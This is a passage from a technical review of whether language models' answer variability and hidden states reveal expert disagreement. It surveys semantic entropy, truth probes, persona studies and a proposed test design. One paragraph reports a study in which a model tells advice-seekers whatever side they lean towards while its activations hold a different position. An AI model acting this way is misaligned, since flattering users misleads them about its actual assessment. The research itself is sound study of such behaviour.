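| Semantic Volume | 20 | computes embeddings | no | none |
| EigenScore | 10 | none | yes | none |
| SIVR | 1 | none | yes | 128 gave satisfactory results |

Gupta and colleagues timed several methods on the same type of graphics processor. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore took 4.89 seconds per question and SelfCheck-Prompt took 13.35, mostly because SelfCheck-Prompt used more samples. Per sample, the times were 0.49 and 0.67 seconds, and with Qwen2.5-7B they were even closer, at 0.57 and 0.61. SIVR doesn't need repeated sampling, but with only one answer it can't show which other answers the model might give.

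Access to the model is often the stricter limit. Many people use language models through a company's online service, which returns text and sometimes token probabilities but no hidden states. EigenScore and SIVR therefore require a model whose weights are available, while Semantic Volume and the version of semantic entropy that counts answers work with any model. Someone with a closed model can still pass its answers through an open one and use that model's hidden states, but this requires running a second model. Someone who runs an open model and has already sampled ten answers can save one hidden state from each with almost no extra time or memory, and so can choose between the measures by accuracy.

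## Comparison with disagreement among experts

Two groups of candidate answers in a model do not establish that experts disagree about the question. A model may alternate between Naypyidaw and Yangon when asked for the capital of Myanmar, although geographers agree that it is Naypyidaw. Experts may also disagree when the model is consistent, as when it recommends a treatment ten times out of ten while specialists argue about whether the treatment works.

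### Four combinations

One real dispute of this kind concerns graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity for people with chronic fatigue syndrome. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised against it in 2021, while a report by IQWiG, a German institute that evaluates medical evidence, was more favourable. *ARCagent* (2026) describes an answer in which xAI's Grok-4.20 treated the therapy as established and mentioned neither NICE's advice nor the conflict.

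In the table below, the questions are real and the counts of answers are invented.

| Experts | Model's answers | Example | Possible reasons for the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | One group | "Is human activity the main cause of warming since 1950?" Ten answers of yes | The model learned the consensus |
| Agree | Several groups | "What is the capital of Myanmar?" Five Naypyidaw, five Yangon | The model lacks the knowledge |
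| Split | One group | "Should doctors recommend graded exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome?" Ten answers of yes | The model learned mostly one side, or its training favoured a single answer |
| Split | Several groups | The same question, with five answers of yes and five of no | The model learned both sides, or it lacks the knowledge and guesses |

Semantic entropy is 0 in both rows with one group of answers and 0.693 in both rows with two groups. Hidden-state groups that matched the answers perfectly would give the same values, so better grouping can't distinguish disputed questions from settled ones. Hidden states would help only if they differed between the two when the pattern of answers was the same.

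Even if a model gives competing answers more often on questions that divide experts, most of its competing answers may come from ignorance. Suppose that experts disagree on 50 of 1,000 questions, and that the model gives competing answers to 60% of those and 20% of the rest. It then gives competing answers to 30 disputed questions and 190 settled ones, so experts disagree on only about one in seven of these questions.

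Uniform answers are just as hard to interpret. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that training, especially reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, rewards language models for predicting the majority label. A model trained this way may give only the more common answer even if its training data included both sides of a dispute. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect.

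A model can also have a good reason to answer a disputed question the same way every time. If it replies "the guidelines conflict" ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, and that reply describes the dispute better than five answers of yes and five of no would.

### Measuring expert disagreement

The most direct way to measure disagreement among experts is to ask many of them the same question. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a survey by Henne and colleagues in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about physics, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right).

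Experts can disagree without splitting into two camps. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera describe two common patterns in the ratings, one spread roughly evenly across the scale and the other concentrated at one end. Neither has two peaks, so a test for bimodality could miss the disagreement even with perfect data from every expert.

When experts choose between fixed options, the entropy of their votes measures the split. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which compares image classifiers with people who label images, uses

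$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$. With two options, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores 0.47. These values are not comparable with semantic entropy divided by ln 10, on which an even split of ten answers scores only 0.30. A fair comparison sorts the experts' and the model's answers into the same categories and uses the same formula for both.

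Researchers often use the standard deviation to measure disagreement among experts' numerical judgements, as *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) does for professional forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. Like a spread score for hidden states, the standard deviation doesn't show whether opinions form separate groups.

Some fields have repeated ratings by a small panel. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, had six experts independently identify the values, such as security or tradition, that 12 people in China expressed in two-hour interviews. They summarised the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

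$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The six experts reached 0.389. Alpha describes a whole set of ratings, so it can't rank the individual questions by how much they divide experts.

A small panel of experts makes many disputed questions look settled. Two raters drawn from an evenly divided profession will agree half the time, while six would all agree only about 3% of the time. With a small panel, it is also hard to tell a dispute from one person's mistake.

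Expert disagreement is easier to measure from guidelines, because conflicts between them are already on record. A guideline may give no recommendation on a question. Epstein (2026) calls questions about such gaps "equipoise" items in *AusClinBench*, a test of language models on Australian medical rules. However, a missing recommendation does not prove that experts disagree, since they may all agree that the evidence is too limited to support one.

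With all of these measures, an ambiguous question can look like a controversy. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined why physicians gave different clinical scores to the same patient notes. Much of the disagreement came from details missing from the question. For example, many notes covered weeks or months, and the question did not specify whether to score the patient's condition on arrival, at its worst or at discharge. The physics survey has a milder form of the problem, because participants were told that words such as "truth" and "reality" have many meanings and were asked to follow their immediate inclination.

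### One model's answers and human disagreement

No published study appears to compare groups in the hidden states of one model's answers with a measured split among experts. The closest comparisons use only the text of the answers.

In *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether semantic entropy predicts disagreement between two people grading the same school student's answer. For each of 2,750 answers, they sampled six short grading rationales from GPT-4 at temperature 1. They compared the semantic entropy of the rationales with the difference between the two human scores.

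The AUROC for detecting large differences between the graders was 0.598. The correlation between entropy and the size of the difference was 0.17, so entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation. The correlation was just above 0.2 in biology and English, but almost 0 in science and English language arts. A signal this weak would be of little use for finding disputed answers.

Individual cases help explain the weak result. In one, both graders gave the same score to an answer meant to compare koalas and pandas with pythons, but GPT-4's rationales had a high entropy of 1.33. One rationale was that the answer had no comparison to pythons, and another was that it mentioned diets without contrasting them. Both describe much the same fault, so the entropy measured variety in the explanations more than doubt about the grade. In another case, the two graders scored an answer about a polymer experiment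 differently, but GPT-4 gave the same rationale every time.

Iyer and colleagues present a third case, an answer about acid rain, as one where entropy and human disagreement are both high. But its entropy was 0.50, the average over all 2,750 answers, so it is a poor example of a model's answers reflecting human disagreement.

Kostina and colleagues made a similar comparison with more experienced raters. They gave the interviews to four open models, using eight combinations of prompt and text division, and measured how much each model's choice of values varied. They then checked whether the choices varied most for the values that the six experts disagreed about most. The best model, Qwen3-30B, had a correlation of 0.457 with the experts.

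Part of that correlation could arise without any sensitivity to disagreement. If a rating records only whether a value is among the top three, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of ratings that include it. A value that appears in none of the ratings of an interview has a standard deviation of 0 for both the model and the experts. Agreement about which values are absent therefore raises the correlation.

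The overall amount of variation also didn't show whether a model varied on the same values as the experts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B varied almost exactly as much as the experts but had the lowest correlation with them. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B varied less than the experts. All of this variation came from changing the prompt, so it reflects both uncertainty about the interview and sensitivity to wording.

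Pizzochero and Dellaferrera compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with physicists and philosophers by having it impersonate each of the 535 survey participants. A prompt might describe an experimental physicist with three years of experience, or a philosopher with a particular view of scientific theories. The model's average ratings were close to the human ones, typically differing by 8.4 percentage points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

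The model's ratings varied much less than the human ratings, even though the prompts described hundreds of different people. The standard deviation of the human ratings was larger than the model's by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The model's ratings mostly followed a bell curve, including on statements where human ratings were spread evenly across the whole scale.

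Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28.9. A model that always answered about 50 would match this mean but show none of the disagreement. The study is a clear example of that risk, although it used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and collected one answer from each persona rather than repeated answers to a single prompt.

### Disagreement between models

Several studies compare human disagreement with differences between models. They use only text and mostly take one answer from each model, so they can't show whether any single model has competing answers.

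In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer questions from financial analysts. At temperature 0, the models rated each transcript on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52.

Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant relationship between how much the models disagreed about a call and subsequent disagreement among analysts or investors. Their measures were the spread of analysts' next forecasts, the error in their average forecast, the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume and the variability of returns.

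This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the models described a text while the analysts predicted future earnings. Analysts could agree that a manager was evasive and still make very different forecasts.

One of the 13 measures gives better evidence that disagreement between models need not reflect disagreement among experts. It was the share of words that were specific, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and the prompt gave explicit rules for counting them. Models agreed least on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.23. Experts would have little to dispute in a word count, so the models probably applied the rules inconsistently or counted badly.

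Models can disagree with one another on the same items that divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts that human coders had also labelled, and the models disagreed much more on the texts that had divided the coders. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions, so the result may apply more to ambiguous questions than to controversial ones.

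AusClinBench tests how models respond when a guideline gives no instruction. Epstein asked 28 models five such questions, and 115 of the 140 answers gave a definite instruction anyway. Each question was paired with a settled one on the same topic. In 23 of the 25 cases where a model withheld an instruction, it committed to an answer on the settled question, so withholding was rarely a sign that the model avoids commitment in general.

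The result supports the concern that a definite answer can keep readers from seeing that a question is unsettled, but five questions are far too few to establish how often this happens. All five concern immunisation, and a single doctor wrote the answer key. Each model answered each question only once without the guideline text, so the 115 answers don't show whether the models would give the same instructions again. They may well do so, since two identical runs of one model on the whole test agreed on 97.2% of answers.

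### What activations represent

Studies of activations instead test whether a model represents a disputed claim differently from a settled one. None of those described here sorts repeated answers to one question into groups.

An informal experiment looked for a "controversy" direction in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It used 20 prompts such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", with five each on political controversies, moral controversies, neutral abstract subjects and neutral concrete ones. The hidden states at the last token were all very similar until the experimenter subtracted their average. The last-layer states then fell into groups that matched the split between abstract and social subjects and concrete and physical ones better than the split between controversial and neutral subjects.

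Five prompts of each kind are too few to rule out a controversy direction, especially in a larger model. The results do show how easily a difference in topic could be mistaken for a difference in controversy. If the disputed questions had all been abstract and the settled ones all concrete, the same hidden states would have appeared to contain a controversy direction.

Work on truth offers a more developed approach. Most probes for truth sort every statement into true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class for statements that are neither. If $K$ stands for what the model has learned, a statement $\phi$ belongs to this class when

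$$P(\phi\mid K)<\zeta\quad\text{and}\quad P(\neg\phi\mid K)<\xi,$$

where $\neg\phi$ is the statement's negation and $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are thresholds. In 16 open models, they found a signal for this class that was distinct from the signals for true and false.

The definition does not distinguish ignorance from controversy. Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. A model that has learned nothing about a claim and a model that has learned equally strong arguments for both sides may each give the claim and its negation a probability of 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as one kind of "neither" statement, but their test statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The third signal could therefore indicate only that the names are unfamiliar.

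*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares these invented statements with statements from well-known fiction, such as one about the city of Bikini Bottom. It measures how far the activations of each kind lie from those of true statements, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. The table gives averages over 16 models.

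| Subject | True to false | True to invented | True to fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.40 | 0.58 | 2.28 |
| Medical uses of drugs | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| Word definitions | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.41 |

Invented statements lay close to ordinary true and false ones, while fictional statements lay much further away. Part of the difference may come from spelling, because the fictional names, unlike the invented ones, had unusual letter combinations. Even so, the results give no reason to expect all "neither" statements to share one region. Disputed claims might lie near the invented statements, near the fictional ones, or somewhere else, and Dies and colleagues leave them to future work.

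*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to separating what people believe from what is true. It compared false claims that were widely believed in some past era with false claims that were not. The direction of a probe that distinguished the two was nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe, so the probes detected different properties. But claims that people once believed also tend to sound plausible, and the first probe may have detected plausibility instead of past belief.

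A single model can also represent either side of a political dispute. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on thousands of uncontroversial statements, then applied them to 360 controversial ones, both with no persona and when the model was instructed to respond as an American liberal or conservative. Without a persona, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate on uncontroversial statements.

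For claims that liberals usually endorse, one probe on Llama 3.1 8B gave a median probability of truth of 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative persona. The probe was the same each time, so the change came from the model's hidden states.

These results suggest that a model can give one group of answers to a neutral prompt and still be able to represent the opposite view. They don't show that the model represents both views at once, because each persona requires a separate run. The disputes are also between political groups rather than experts. Some involve claims that the evidence contradicts, such as massive fraud in the 2020 US election, and experts may largely agree about those.

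The opposite mismatch occurs when a model's answers change but its internal position does not. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), users asked for advice while leaning towards one side of a question. On public policy, Mistral's Ministral followed the user's lean almost every time. A probe on its activations still identified which side the model chose when forced to pick one, with an accuracy of 0.88 against a baseline of 0.53. Researchers who collected the answers given to users with different leanings could find two groups of texts and mistake the model's agreeableness for a dispute.

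### Settled science and sceptical users

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) examined questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution on which experts agree. The user's message was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, while the question stayed the same. Three open models produced 135,000 responses.

The models maintained their support for the consensus on climate change in single replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of phrases asserting the consensus almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, when the user was strongly sceptical. The rate rose by 0.054 in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed in Mistral-7B. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker.

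A linear probe perfectly distinguished neutral from strongly sceptical prompts in Llama and Qwen, but reached only 72% in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers stayed the same because the model largely failed to represent the scepticism. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the reported intervals correspond to about 50 prompts per model. Mistral's answers also changed after five increasingly sceptical messages, so its hidden states must have carried some information about the user's attitude.

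The probe detected the user's attitude, which is evident from the words of the prompt. It does not show whether the model represents the science as disputed. These questions had a clear consensus, and the prompt alone can separate hidden states, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with differently framed questions. The probe results also show that two models can give steady answers while their activations are quite different.

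### A test that would decide the matter

A direct test would need questions with known expert splits and repeated answers from one open model. It could work as follows.

1. Collect about 100 questions in each of four classes: disputed, ambiguous, settled with consistent answers from the model, and settled with competing answers. Match them by topic, length and format, for example by taking a disputed and a settled recommendation about the same disease.
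2. Have at least 20 specialists answer each question independently and describe how they understood it. Then clarify the wording and ask again. A question counts as disputed only if the split remains when everyone reads it the same way.
3. Sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 from one fixed prompt, and repeat this with two other wordings. Analyse each wording separately. Ask for short answers, and treat "experts disagree" as a separate answer.
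4. Save the hidden states at a token and layer chosen on other questions. Measure their spread and separation, and compare the groups with those from a simulated single group.
5. Predict the experts' split from the text alone, then add the hidden-state measures and see how much the prediction improves. Keep all questions on one topic together, so that no topic appears in both training and testing.

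The text-only baseline needs to be strong because a model's training data may describe a subject as controversial, and the model's hidden states could reflect that description without representing the competing answers. The baseline should include the words and length of the question, the semantic entropy of the answers, and the model's reply when someone asks it directly whether experts disagree.

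*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much the measured advantage of hidden states depends on the baseline. In predicting whether unfinished answers would turn out correct, hidden states beat simple surface features by 0.243 in AUROC, but beat a classifier using word frequencies by only 0.118. A fine-tuned language model, using only the text, outperformed that classifier, and the paper concludes that, across questions, hidden states do not beat every method that uses only the visible text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* scores the text baselines and the probe on the same data splits, which is a useful precaution.

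The most informative comparison is between questions with the same pattern of sampled answers. Among questions with evenly split answers, it tests whether the hidden states distinguish questions that divide experts from those the model merely can't answer. Among questions with ten identical answers, it tests whether the hidden states distinguish questions experts still dispute from those they agree on. If the hidden states make these distinctions on new topics and beat the text baseline, they contain information about the dispute that the answers lack. If they only match the baseline, reading them adds nothing for this purpose.

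The number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a score is only guessing, the standard error of its AUROC is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

for $m$ disputed and $n$ settled questions. With 100 of each, this is 0.04, so an AUROC of 0.6 would stand out from guessing. With five of each, as in AusClinBench, it is 0.19, and even an AUROC of 0.8 could be chance.

The ratings from the physics survey are public, so a small version of the test is already possible. The survey's 30 statements would give a standard error of about 0.11 if half of them counted as disputed. That sample is large enough to try out the procedure, but the test could easily miss a moderate effect.
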